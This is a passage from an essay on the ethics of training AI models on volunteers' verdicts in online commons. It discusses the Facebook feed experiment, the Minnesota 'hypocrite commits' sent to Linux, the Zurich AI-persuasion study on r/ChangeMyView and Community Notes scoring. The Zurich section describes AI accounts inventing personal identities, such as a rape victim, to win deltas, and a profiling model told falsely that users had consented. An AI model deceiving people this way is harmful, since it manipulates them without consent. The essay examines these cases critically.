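| The same lab submits patches and records only merges | Arguable | Strong, since maintainers do the work |
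| A company posts comments or submits patches with its own money | Usually not | The same as for the lab |

A company with no ethics board could pay an independent one to review its studies, and the Common Rule allows an institution to rely on a board it doesn't run. But a company outside the rule has no duty to seek review, and a board applying the usual criteria might not consider the maintainers' labor or the later uses of the model. *The Menlo Report* would at least require considering the software's users, who never see the pull request but suffer if a maintainer merges a bad one.

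The reasons behind the Common Rule apply even to studies without federal funding, because people can't decide whether to take part in something they haven't heard about. Developers would also find it hard to show that a study needs human subjects at all, since they can already learn a good deal from archives, replicas and paid panels. They should be able to say what live verdicts would add.

Dittrich and colleagues say that justice requires researchers not to target specific populations for convenience. This is broader than the Belmont commission's concern for people who were poor, sick or confined to institutions. Many maintainers are well-paid engineers who can close a pull request in seconds, so it would be a stretch to call them vulnerable. But commons appeal to AI developers largely because their judgments are public and free, which is a form of convenience.

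### Facebook's altered feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment that fell into this gap between product testing and research. It changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Each affected post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. Facebook then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. Those who had seen fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about a tenth of a percentage point.

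Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Nobody had asked the users for permission, and the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. The policy did not mention research until about four months after the January 2012 experiment.

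The ethics board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and Hancock had seen only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern. Its editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company's practices had not been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

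Facebook could have run the same experiment that week as an ordinary product test. Companies routinely compare versions of their services, usually without publishing the results. The paper drew criticism because it presented the test as science, and Facebook would probably have avoided that criticism by keeping the results to itself. A model developer could likewise train on a commons in secret, and if criticism falls only on those who publish, it will attract less than a developer who explains what it did. After the controversy, Facebook set up an internal process for reviewing research, but the reviewers in such a process answer to the company.

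### From public text to live contributions

The Common Rule leaves most research on public text unregulated. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the rule's protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI, and notes concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Those concerns about archives are real, but a live contribution also requires somebody to respond or decide not to, and it can change the article, program or argument that other people came for. People who have made decisions in public haven't thereby agreed to make more of them on request.

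Accepting a site's terms of service might count as agreeing to an experiment. *The Menlo Report* says researchers and ethics boards should take such agreements into account, whether they support research or restrict it. It also allows that a platform's owner may be able to consent on behalf of customers when researchers can't practicably ask them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* points out that researchers and their subjects may not fully understand a venue's terms. A platform's owner is also poorly placed to consent for the volunteers in a commons. Microsoft, for example, owns GitHub and sells coding agents, so it has its own interest in what agents may do there, and it doesn't review the patches sent to most of the projects it hosts.

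An open invitation to contribute is better evidence of agreement. Many projects ask strangers to send patches, and their maintainers know that newcomers learn from having patches rejected. Some newcomers take what they learned to a paying job. A developer could reasonably ask why a model shouldn't learn the same way.

Dittrich and colleagues say that consent to one research purpose shouldn't count as consent to another. An invitation to submit patches is even weaker grounds for assuming consent, because it wasn't for research at all. Maintainers spend time teaching newcomers partly because some of them stay and take on work. By inviting patches, they have agreed to judge changes that somebody thinks will help the project, not a model's exploratory attempts.

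### Who can agree for a community

*The Menlo Report* states that one person's consent doesn't imply the consent of other members of a group. The Common Rule lets a legally authorized representative consent for someone else, but forum moderators have no such authority over other adults.

Individual consent has limits because what happens in a commons rarely affects just one person. If nine people in a thread agree to debate an AI and the tenth objects, the tenth still has to skip past the debate or leave. An edit to a wiki reaches every reader of the article. Members deciding separately whether to take part also can't limit the total number of contributions. Only the community can decide to accept, say, at most 20 labeled patches a month. The British Psychological Society's *Ethics guidelines for internet-mediated research* partly address this by making respect for "individuals and communities"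 their first principle, whereas the Common Rule defines its subjects as individuals.

US rules for emergency medical research provide a partial precedent. Researchers testing a treatment for people who arrive unconscious often can't get consent in time, so the Food and Drug Administration requires them to consult the community the patients will come from and to announce the study publicly. The consultation is an added safeguard and doesn't count as the patients' consent. The FDA also limits this exception to the consent requirement to life-threatening conditions, so it wouldn't cover a developer who wants better merge rates.

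For most training runs, a developer would therefore need both kinds of agreement. The community would decide whether the run could take place and on what terms, and individuals would then choose whether to deal with the agent. Giving individuals that choice is fairly easy in a software project, because maintainers who object can leave the agent's labeled patches to colleagues who don't mind them. It is harder on a forum, where one option is to confine the agent to threads whose authors have opted in.

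### Does telling people spoil the measurement?

Researchers often hide an experiment because people behave differently when they know about it. The Belmont commission allowed incomplete disclosure only if it was truly necessary to the research, any undisclosed risks were minimal, and the researchers had an adequate plan to explain the experiment to participants afterwards when appropriate. The commission also distinguished cases where disclosure would invalidate the research from those where it would merely inconvenience the investigator.

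Some studies meet the first condition. For example, a label would ruin a study of how persuasive people find an argument when they think a person wrote it. Training usually has a different aim. A developer who intends to label the finished agent needs to know how people respond to a labeled agent, so labeling it during training makes the verdicts more relevant. If the developer intends to leave the finished agent unlabeled, the objection to secrecy applies to the product as well.

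The Instagram experiment suggests that disclosure is practical, because its agent mentioned the research project in every question and still improved. Researchers can also blind participants without keeping the whole study secret. METR's maintainers didn't know whether each patch came from a person or an AI, but they had agreed to review patches on those terms. A project could similarly agree to a month in which some patches arrive unlabeled and the developer identifies them at the end.

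Disclosure can make the reward less accurate. Maintainers who know that their verdicts train a commercial model may judge it more harshly or reject good patches in protest, and pranksters on a forum may upvote nonsense to see what the model does next. The developer can fairly complain about the pranks. But a developer who keeps people uninformed so that they can't protest is getting around their refusal. If so many maintainers would refuse that the training would fail, the developer has learned that it lacks their consent.

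The commission proposed the standard of a "reasonable volunteer" for deciding how much to tell people. A reasonable volunteer would presumably want to know that the contributor is an AI, that a verdict will change the model, who will own the result, and whether some attempts are exploratory. The commission also said that researchers should always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. A model can't reliably tell from a conversation whether it is in training, so the developer would have to plan how such questions will be answered. A link on the agent's account to a page kept by the developer would be enough.

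### Withdrawing after the model has learned

When an ethics board waives consent, it often requires researchers to tell participants about the study afterwards and let them have their data destroyed, as *The Menlo Report* describes. A developer who has trained a model on a maintainer's verdict can delete the record of that verdict, but deleting it doesn't undo the change to the model's weights.

US guidance on medical and behavioral research lets investigators keep using information they gathered before a person withdrew, and nobody can remove one patient's data from the published average of a finished trial. Withdrawal mainly protects people from what researchers would do to them afterward. A maintainer who withdraws should therefore receive no more patches from the training run, which is easy to arrange.

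But a trial's average is a fact that anyone can use, while a trained model is often a product that its owner sells. Some people may object to having helped build it, and an apology after the update wouldn't resolve that objection. The developer could hold each verdict for a week before training on it, to give people time to object. This would roughly double the delay for a typical merge and make the data more off-policy. The developer could also keep earlier copies of the model and retrain from one of them if a whole community withdrew. That would be expensive, but the community could make it a condition of permission. If the developer is unwilling to do either, it should tell people before they start that their influence on the model will be permanent.

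### Rules that communities wrote for themselves

Some online commons have written their own rules for researchers rather than wait for ethics boards. Under the English Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not, the site is "not a public laboratory." Research that only analyzes articles and discussions is usually uncontroversial, because the material is open to everyone. The policy forbids projects that disrupt the community or damage articles, even temporarily, and researchers who ignore it can lose their editing privileges. Anyone planning something potentially controversial should first raise it at the Village pump, the site's main discussion page. The policy also asks researchers to be open about their institutions and intentions, and to respect editors who ask not to be subjects. The Linux kernel's developers also wrote rules for researchers, after being subjects of an experiment themselves.

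Wikipedia's ban on disruptive projects covers cases that the Common Rule leaves out. It applies whether or not the experimenter has a federal grant, and it covers damage to an article even if no individual is harmed. A company can't escape the ban by describing its model training as product development. Wikipedia separately requires operators to get approval, often after a short trial, before they run a bot, so it already has a procedure for permitting automated edits and limiting their number.

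The policy also may not cover a model that makes only useful edits, since such a model would not obviously disrupt anything, even if it were learning from every revert. Editors can't enforce a rule about training they don't know is happening, so a developer can avoid a refusal by not asking, and may never be caught. Communities can only partly fix this themselves, because the companies that own the models would also have to publish which live verdicts they train on.

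### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer's *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) is probably the best reply to Facebook's critics. Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, describes an "A/B illusion," in which people see an experiment on a practice as more suspect than imposing that practice on everyone. Few people complain when a company switches all its users to version A on a hunch, even though those users are subject to an untested practice and nobody learns anything from it. If the company instead gives half of them A and half B to find out which is better, people object that it is treating them as guinea pigs.

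Meyer argues that critics of Facebook's experiment compared it with a safe, well-understood alternative that did not exist. Facebook's algorithm was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how the selection affected their moods. Some people feared that friends' cheerful posts made users miserable. If the normal feed was harmful, it was harming everybody, and the company needed an experiment to find out.

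Meyer and colleagues later tested the illusion in a 2019 paper, *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often rated a comparison of two policies as inappropriate even when they found it appropriate to impose either one on everybody. But Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found in their own studies that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. Meyer's moral argument doesn't depend on how common the illusion is, though. If either practice would be acceptable by itself, critics need to explain what is wrong with comparing them.

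The argument works well for people who run an institution. A hospital's managers have to choose some safety procedure, and Wikipedia's editors have to choose some policy on AI-written text. If a project can't decide between two rules for AI patches, it could try each on half of the patches and see which saves more time. Requiring individual consent from everyone affected might leave the project guessing which rule is better. Its members can at least argue with the people who made the decision.

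This argument works much less well for an outside developer. Facebook was entitled to choose a feed for its users, but an AI company isn't entitled to choose what Linux merges or what r/ChangeMyView reads. If the company ran no experiment, the maintainers would have fewer patches to review, not an untested practice of the company's choosing. A model exploring during training also tries things that nobody would adopt as a policy, which breaks the assumption that both options are acceptable. And Facebook could use its results to improve the feed for the same users, while a commons may get nothing back.

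Meyer's argument is still persuasive in one case. Suppose a company's customers already use its agent to open honestly labeled pull requests in projects that accept them, and the company then starts training on which ones are merged. If it sends no extra patches and doesn't make them riskier, each maintainer does the same work as before. It would be odd to accept the agent but treat learning from its mistakes as a serious imposition on the people who pointed them out. The remaining complaint is about the use of public records, much like the one about archives.

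That case holds only if training doesn't change what the maintainers receive. But once the company trains on merges, it has a reason to send more patches and to let the agent experiment. A public limit on the number of patches and a commitment not to experiment on live projects would let others hold the company to those conditions.

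## Two communities that were not asked: the Linux kernel and r/ChangeMyView

Two groups of university researchers have experimented on a public commons without first asking the people who run it. One group sent patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the other posted comments on r/ChangeMyView. Neither group was training a model on the responses, but both submitted contributions to volunteers, hid the purpose and recorded the verdicts, as a developer training without permission would. Both communities found out, so their objections are well documented.

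### Five patches from two invented people

Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Wu's supervisor, Kangjie Lu, wanted to know whether an attacker could add a security hole to open-source software by submitting patches. They looked for code that was only one condition short of being vulnerable. Suppose two parts of a program use the same piece of memory under different names, and a patch makes the program release that memory when some operation fails. The patch looks like routine cleanup, but if the second part goes on using the memory, an attacker may be able to exploit the flaw, which programmers call a use-after-free. Wu and Lu used the term "hypocrite commit" for a patch that fixes something minor but also supplies the missing condition for a hidden flaw. A commit is a change recorded in a project's history.

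For part of the study, which needed only archives, Wu and Lu collected 138 old patches that had introduced bugs and tried to work out why reviewers had missed them. In *Retour sur l'affaire des « patchs hypocrites » de l'Université du Minnesota*, the most detailed account of the affair, gouttegd (2022) laments that they didn't stop there, because the archival work could have made an interesting paper.

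Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, described a procedure meant to protect Linux users during the live part of their study. They would email a flawed patch to the kernel's developers and wait for a maintainer to reply that it looked good. Then they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one. They kept each patch under five lines to save reviewers' time, and apologized for wasting some of it.

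In August 2020 the kernel's developers received five patches on their public mailing lists from two email accounts, under the names James Bond and George Acosta.

| Date | Sender | What the researchers meant to send | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | "James Bond" | A real fix, sent from the wrong account by mistake | Ignored it |
| August 9 | "James Bond" | A flawed patch | Rejected it the next day, because the bug it claimed to fix wasn't a bug |
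| August 20 | "George Acosta" | A flawed patch | Rejected it the same day and suggested solutions, which the sender ignored |
| August 20 | "George Acosta" | A flawed patch that was in fact valid | Accepted it a week later |
| August 21 | "James Bond" | A flawed patch | Suggested a better approach, after which the sender apologized and dropped it |

Only the valid patch reached the code. Wu and Lu had meant it as a trap but wrote a valid patch by mistake. It added an error message, and a maintainer of the kernel's cryptography code accepted it into his development branch. Kernel developers later removed it because its listed author did not exist. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, gives the fate of each patch in *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025) and points out that the researchers' paper still described this one as invalid. If Wu and Lu believed that, their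 safeguard failed the only time a maintainer accepted one of their traps.

The paper's abstract wrongly claimed that the researchers had introduced several exploitable flaws into the latest kernel. The Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the kernel's development, also made a large claim when it concluded that the review processes "worked as intended", in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Developers did reject all three patches with real flaws. But the planted bug was not always the reason, according to the Linux news site LWN, whose account makes up most of *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Three rejections, some of them for other reasons, are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch deliberate sabotage. Kroah-Hartman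 followed "Our development model works!" with "We got lucky" in his own slides.

### The ethics board and the question of permission

Wu and Lu had not consulted their university's ethics board before sending the patches because they thought they were studying a process and not people, although the process consisted of people reading patches. Outsiders saw the problem as soon as Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists asked the conference that had accepted the paper to reconsider. They also worried that automated tools, which copy changes from the newest kernel into older versions, might copy a flawed patch without the later change that fixed it.

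The researchers then went to the ethics board, which decided that the study was not human research and gave them a formal letter of exemption. The conference's organizers later concluded that the board hadn't received enough detail about the experiments. Their own reviewers, however, had scored the paper in the top 5% of submissions, Corbet (2021) reports in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*. One committee member had briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody took it up.

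Nobody in charge of Linux had approved the research. In their apology, published by the university as *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they "knew we could not ask the maintainers of Linux for permission", since the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Anyone who tests vigilance faces this problem, and companies deal with it whenever they send their staff a fake phishing email. A reader made that comparison in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), arguing that critics were exaggerating a trivial waste of time into a grave breach of ethics. Another reader replied that someone senior has approved a phishing test, and that employees have usually accepted terms that cover it.

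Wu and Lu ended up close to the second reader's view. Their letter to the conference withdrawing the paper said that they should have had the community's leaders approve the goals and methods beforehand (Wu and Lu, 2021). A few leaders can approve a test without every reviewer knowing about it.

### The honest patches that led to the ban

Kernel developers banned the university eight months after the August 2020 patches, over other patches unrelated to the experiment.

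On April 6, 2021, Aditya Pakki, another doctoral student in Lu's group, posted fixes for bugs reported by an experimental static-analysis tool, which searches code for mistakes without running it. Several developers replied that one of the bugs wasn't real. By then the hypocrite commits paper was circulating, and on April 20 Kroah-Hartman concluded that the group was again submitting bad patches on purpose. "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches," he wrote, in a message that LWN reproduced. Pakki accused him of slander. The next day Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject all contributions from the university and remove its earlier ones, and he posted a list of 190 patches to undo.

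His suspicion was wrong. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes the April patches as superfluous and of poor quality, but sent in good faith. The advisory board had already said much the same on April 22. Many later accounts confuse the two episodes. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* attributes the ban to "a couple of" research projects that purposely introduced faulty code, when there was only one. Some kernel developers noticed the same confusion on their own side. Although Kroah-Hartman was still describing commits from the university's addresses as "bad faith" on April 29, Machek (2021) pointed out on the mailing list that the university had deceived nobody in 2021 and asked, "Do we owe them apology, too?"

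The ban was also partly misdirected, since it covered the university's email addresses, which the two invented contributors hadn't used. But when Kroah-Hartman imposed it, the researchers had not yet disclosed which patches were false or how many, so he couldn't know that the experiment was over. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, offered a better argument for punishing a whole university over one research group. He argued that if its ethics board thought such a study wasn't research on people, nobody at the university was supervising studies like it, and excluding everyone might be the only sensible response.

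### What the second review found

The Linux Foundation wrote to the university on April 23, asking for a list of every deliberately flawed patch, the withdrawal of the paper, and ethics review and consent in any future experiments on people. The researchers apologized the next day and withdrew the paper on April 26, saying they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have anyone take it as a model. They did not identify their patches until April 27.

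Meanwhile the kernel's developers were rereading everything they had accepted from the university. The advisory board published the result on May 5, and Tom's Hardware gives its full breakdown of 435 commits:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of a fix | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
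| Removal requested by the author | 1 |

Gouttegd went through the board's full list, counted 442 commits, and found that 78 of them (18%) were faulty when the maintainers accepted them. All 78 contained ordinary mistakes, and none was a hypocrite commit. Most of the mistakes were in the error handling of obscure hardware drivers, where few people would ever run into them. A training system that used merges as a reward would have given full marks to all 78 faulty patches.

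The rereading took two weeks. Kroah-Hartman credits 95 developers with helping, while a reader of LWN counted 85 names in the report. An experiment with four deceptive patches led volunteers and paid engineers to check more than 400 honest ones. Some of that work resulted from Kroah-Hartman's mistake about the April patches, which was easy to make because the research group had submitted its earlier patches under false names.

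Kees Cook, who had presented the report for the advisory board, accepted the apology warmly and thanked the group for the real bugs it had fixed over the years (Cook, 2021). But Kroah-Hartman says that he and Cook refused when a professor at the university asked in November 2021 whether the group could start sending patches again. Patches began arriving in December anyway, and in January developers found that they were incorrect. The university admitted in February that it had never held the promised training. In April 2022 it brought in a kernel developer to help.

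### The kernel's rules for researchers

In March 2022 the advisory board published the rules it had promised, the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*. They allow anyone to study public code, commits and mailing lists if the research follows ordinary ethical standards. But research on how developers behave requires full disclosure to the individual developers involved and their explicit agreement. This is stricter than what Wu and Lu proposed in their withdrawal letter, because approval from the leaders would not be enough.

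Under the guidelines, every patch counts as an interaction with a person. Developers have "already consented to receiving good faith contributions", but not to deliberately flawed patches, which can drain their time and morale, damage trust in the contributor's whole organization, and put users at risk.

It is unclear how these rules apply to training a model. A company could argue that its agent's patches are good-faith contributions and that recording merges is passive research on public data. A maintainer could answer that learning what makes reviewers approve a patch is research on developers' behavior, and that an exploratory patch is hardly a good-faith contribution.

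The passage on surveys is probably a better guide to what the developers object to. The guidelines discourage all surveys, even though surveys are honest, harmless and easy to delete. The objection is that a survey is a "one-way demand" on busy people, who get nothing back. A training run gives them something back if it sends a good fix, but it is closer to a survey if it sends eight variations on a bad one.

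Researchers who send patches must also explain how they found the problem, why they think the change is correct and how they tested it. The guidelines recommend that first-time contributors have someone else vet a patch privately before posting it, and developers can require this of people whose work has been poor. An AI company that hired engineers to do this vetting would have a paid panel, and could train on the panel's verdicts instead of the maintainers'.

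### Sixteen drafts for every comment

The University of Zurich researchers who experimented on r/ChangeMyView have remained anonymous. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they posted AI-written comments on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025. They filtered out posts that a model would need knowledge of recent events to answer, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, the models also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on past comments that had earned deltas.

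For each post, the system wrote 16 replies. A language model judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers kept 478 of them for the analysis.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
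|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, fine-tuned on delta-winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

These figures exclude more than half of the posts because somebody later deleted them. This could inflate the AI's success rate, since people who dislike the replies they get may delete their post, and they are unlikely to have awarded a delta first. But if the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the excluded posts had produced one, the overall rate would still have been between 6% and 7%, more than twice the human rate. The researchers don't say whether they also removed deleted posts from the human baseline, so even this comparison is imperfect. The people who wrote the excluded posts were still subjects of the experiment.

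The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, whereas each AI comment was chosen over 15 other candidates. But the comparison also favors people in one way, because it credits a reply with any delta awarded in the discussion that followed it. The researchers also ran a tougher test against individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalized comments did better than 99% of these members, and better than 98% of the experts among them, who already had at least 30 deltas. So whatever the exact multiple, the AI comments were very good at earning deltas by the forum's standards.

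The reason the AI accounts earned deltas is much less clear. Some of them claimed experiences they couldn't have had, and none of the three conditions ruled this out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a good argument from that of a false personal story.

### The model that learned from deltas

The fine-tuned model is the closest anyone has publicly come to training a model on this forum's verdicts and then using it on the forum's members. It did worst of the three, earning deltas at about half the rate of the generic models, which had no special training on deltas.

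The experiment is weak evidence that the forum's verdicts are poor training data. The generic and personalized comments came from a mixture of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned comments all came from GPT-4o. The other two models may have been better at persuading people, and drafts from different models also give a tournament more variety. The confidence intervals also overlap slightly.

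Fine-tuning on successful comments teaches a model to write like the people who earned deltas, and most people on the forum are much less persuasive than the generic models turned out to be. It is a form of archive training, with no penalty for failure, whereas reinforcement learning from live deltas would favor whatever earned them. The Zurich researchers never updated a model on the deltas its own comments received. Their tournament was still closer to reinforcement learning in some ways, because it picked the draft that a judge rated best, whether or not it sounded like a member of the forum.

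### The argument over the Zurich experiment

The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch reported that the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher had reviewed every comment, so someone on the team had presumably read these claims and allowed them. The team also lied to the model it used to guess people's characteristics, telling it that the users "have provided informed consent" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes these instructions.

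The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in, but said this time the researchers had not asked first and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief lawyer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands.

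The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but they defended the study. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion had mostly used paid participants who knew they were being watched, and who may not respond as they would in an argument they care about. Telling members that a comment came from an AI would have made the study unfeasible. The researchers also thought the setting was ethical, because people come to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their own views, and they thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had a point about its importance, because according to their abstract no member ever raised the suspicion that these comments were AI-written, and a propagandist with the same tools would not disclose using them.

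The university changed its position under pressure. The researchers wrote that its ethics committee had approved the study. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team plainly ignored the part about the rules. When the moderators complained, the ethics commission issued the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to stop publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks, "trauma etc.", minimal. After the story spread, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with the communities beforehand.

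Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* what she would have checked. Her conditions for doing research without consent are close to those US ethics boards apply. She thought the study was probably not low-risk because an AI had posed as a trauma therapist, though she admitted she might not have foreseen that. She also treated the community's permission as a separate requirement, just as researchers working in a school ask the administration before approaching anyone.

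Hurst's last requirement shows a gap in the researchers' defense. They may have had to keep the experiment secret from members for the measurement to work, but they could have told the moderators. The moderators might well have refused, and the researchers may have expected that, but it is a poor excuse for not asking. The researchers also didn't need to invent victims to answer their question. They could have rejected any draft that claimed a personal history, and the results would have been easier to interpret.

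### How a training run would compare

A company that trained a model on merges or deltas without permission would differ from both groups of researchers, sometimes to its advantage.

| | Linux | r/ChangeMyView | Unannounced training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To expose a weakness in patch review | To measure how well AI persuades | To improve a model |
| Deception | False names, deliberate flaws | Hidden AI, invented identities | Hidden purpose, perhaps hidden AI |
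| Scale | Five patches | Comments on 1,061 posts | Probably thousands of contributions, repeated as the model changes |
| What people can undo | The patches, but only after rereading 435 commits | The comments, but not their effect on readers | The contributions, but not easily what the model learned |
| What the community gets | A warning, and one valid patch | Arguments its members had asked for, and a warning | Whatever good contributions the model makes |

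The company's purpose is harder to defend than the researchers'. Both groups of researchers could say they were warning people about a danger and that their findings would be public. In the Zurich case, the danger was a model unusually good at changing minds on a forum, which is what training on deltas would produce.

The company is less culpable for deception, because it doesn't need to plant bugs or invent rape victims. But any deception it does practice is harder to excuse, since most training doesn't depend on people being unaware of it.

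Scale is harder to judge than it appears from the table. The Linux developers reacted to not knowing which patches to trust, rather than to the number of patches, and had to recheck everything from the same source. A company caught running a secret training run after several thousand merges could leave projects with the same problem on a far larger scale, especially if some of its agent's patches had been exploratory. Saying afterwards that most of the patches were fine would not help much, since most of Minnesota's were fine too and the developers still had to recheck them.

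The company may have a stronger case than the researchers on benefit to the community, because a coding agent that fixes real bugs gives a project more than either experiment did. But Lu's group had also been fixing real bugs for years, and Cook was grateful for that work. The group still lost much of the goodwill it had earned because of its experiment.

### If every contribution were honest and labeled

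An AI company that learned from these cases could have its agent use its own name, state that it is an AI in training, and never plant flaws or invent personal experiences. That would remove several of the objections. Nobody would be tricked into comforting an imaginary victim, and a project that wanted to recheck the agent's patches could quickly find them all.

The objection about work would remain, and the Linux case has unusually direct evidence of it. In April 2021, a known student at a known university sent patches in a good-faith attempt to fix bugs that a machine had found. Developers still had to read them and explain that they were pointless. The patches that arrived from the university that winter were also wrong. Labeling a patch honestly doesn't improve it, and a model early in training would probably send worse patches than a doctoral student.

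Labeling AI comments would not remove the community's right to refuse them. r/ChangeMyView forbids AI-written comments, labeled or not, and the rule has a purpose beyond preventing fraud. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Labels would address the first worry for the comments that carry them, but they wouldn't help a member who came to hear from other people and found a thread full of labeled AI comments.

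Labeling an account also doesn't tell people what the agent knows about them. A labeled account could still read a stranger's last 100 comments and infer their ethnicity and politics before choosing an argument, and most people would want to be told about that. In the Zurich experiment, the delta rate was 18% with this profiling and 17% without it, a difference well within the margin of error, so a developer could probably give it up without losing much persuasiveness. But a reward based on deltas would still reinforce profiling if it helped even slightly, so the developer would have to block the agent's access to people's histories rather than rely on it to stop using them.

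## Training with a community's permission: AI writers in Community Notes

Unlike r/ChangeMyView, which objects to AI comments, some communities might want a model's help and let its developer learn from their verdicts, as long as they could identify the model's contributions and reduce their number when they became a nuisance. Community Notes comes closest to testing this arrangement. It has accepted notes from labeled AI writers since September 2025, limits how many they can submit, and publishes its data.

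### Members as partners

Zent and colleagues make the general case for working with communities on such terms, in "collaborative testbeds" where members help test and correct the model. They cite the Zurich experiment and the hypocrite commits, which came from their own university, as examples of the harm researchers do when they put their own goals first.

Much of their argument concerns the quality of the feedback. Developers often collect preferences from people who have no stake in the result, ask them once, and average the answers, and the average may suit nobody. Zent and colleagues imagine a mental health forum whose moderation model removes either too much or too little. The members disagree about which topics are harmful, but after a discussion they agree to put warnings on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harmful behavior. A developer who only counted votes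 on individual posts would probably have missed that distinction.

Zent and colleagues suggest that researchers start with the rules and guides a community has already written, so that members don't have to explain the basics. The researchers then bring examples of the model's output to a public discussion. Members write their conclusions into the community's guides, and the researchers update the model to match. In an example set on r/ChangeMyView, the researchers change only a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity as it runs, and leave its weights alone. Zent and colleagues like this approach because it takes few resources. The change would also be easy to reverse.

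This is more demanding than training on verdicts with permission. A merge or an upvote doesn't include the reasons members would give in a discussion. A developer could obey every limit a community set and still use its members mainly as a source of scores.

Zent and colleagues warn that open discussions may attract people who want to sabotage the model, and that they tend to favor organizers and frequent posters over the many members who mostly read. They add that some communities are so tired of researchers that they have banned surveys, and that a real partnership has to let a community decline. Critics may say that talk of partnership gives researchers an excuse not to pay anyone, and Zent and colleagues largely agree, because participation is work. Their detailed examples are hypothetical, but they point to real collaborations, such as Wikipedia editors' work on models that rate the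 quality of edits.

### How X decides which notes to show

In Community Notes, volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favors contributions approved by people who usually disagree. The algorithm tries to predict every rating with this equation:

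r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the rating that user u gives to note n. The term μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u reflects how generous rater u is. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product raises the prediction when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The note's intercept, i_n, measures approval that the raters' viewpoints can't explain. X uses this intercept as the note's helpfulness score.

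Suppose that raters fall into two camps, with f_u at +1 and −1, that μ is 0.5, and that everyone is equally generous. One note gets 90 ratings from the first camp, all helpful, and 10 from the second, all not helpful. The algorithm has to fit these two averages:

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0. This note has 90% approval, but viewpoint explains all of it. If 80% of each camp finds another note helpful and the rest don't, its f_n is 0 and its i_n is 0.3. The second note scores higher despite its lower approval rate, and extra votes from the first camp would not raise the first note's score, however many there were.

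The algorithm infers raters' positions from their past ratings, without labels marking them as left or right. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these positions closely match political ideology in practice.

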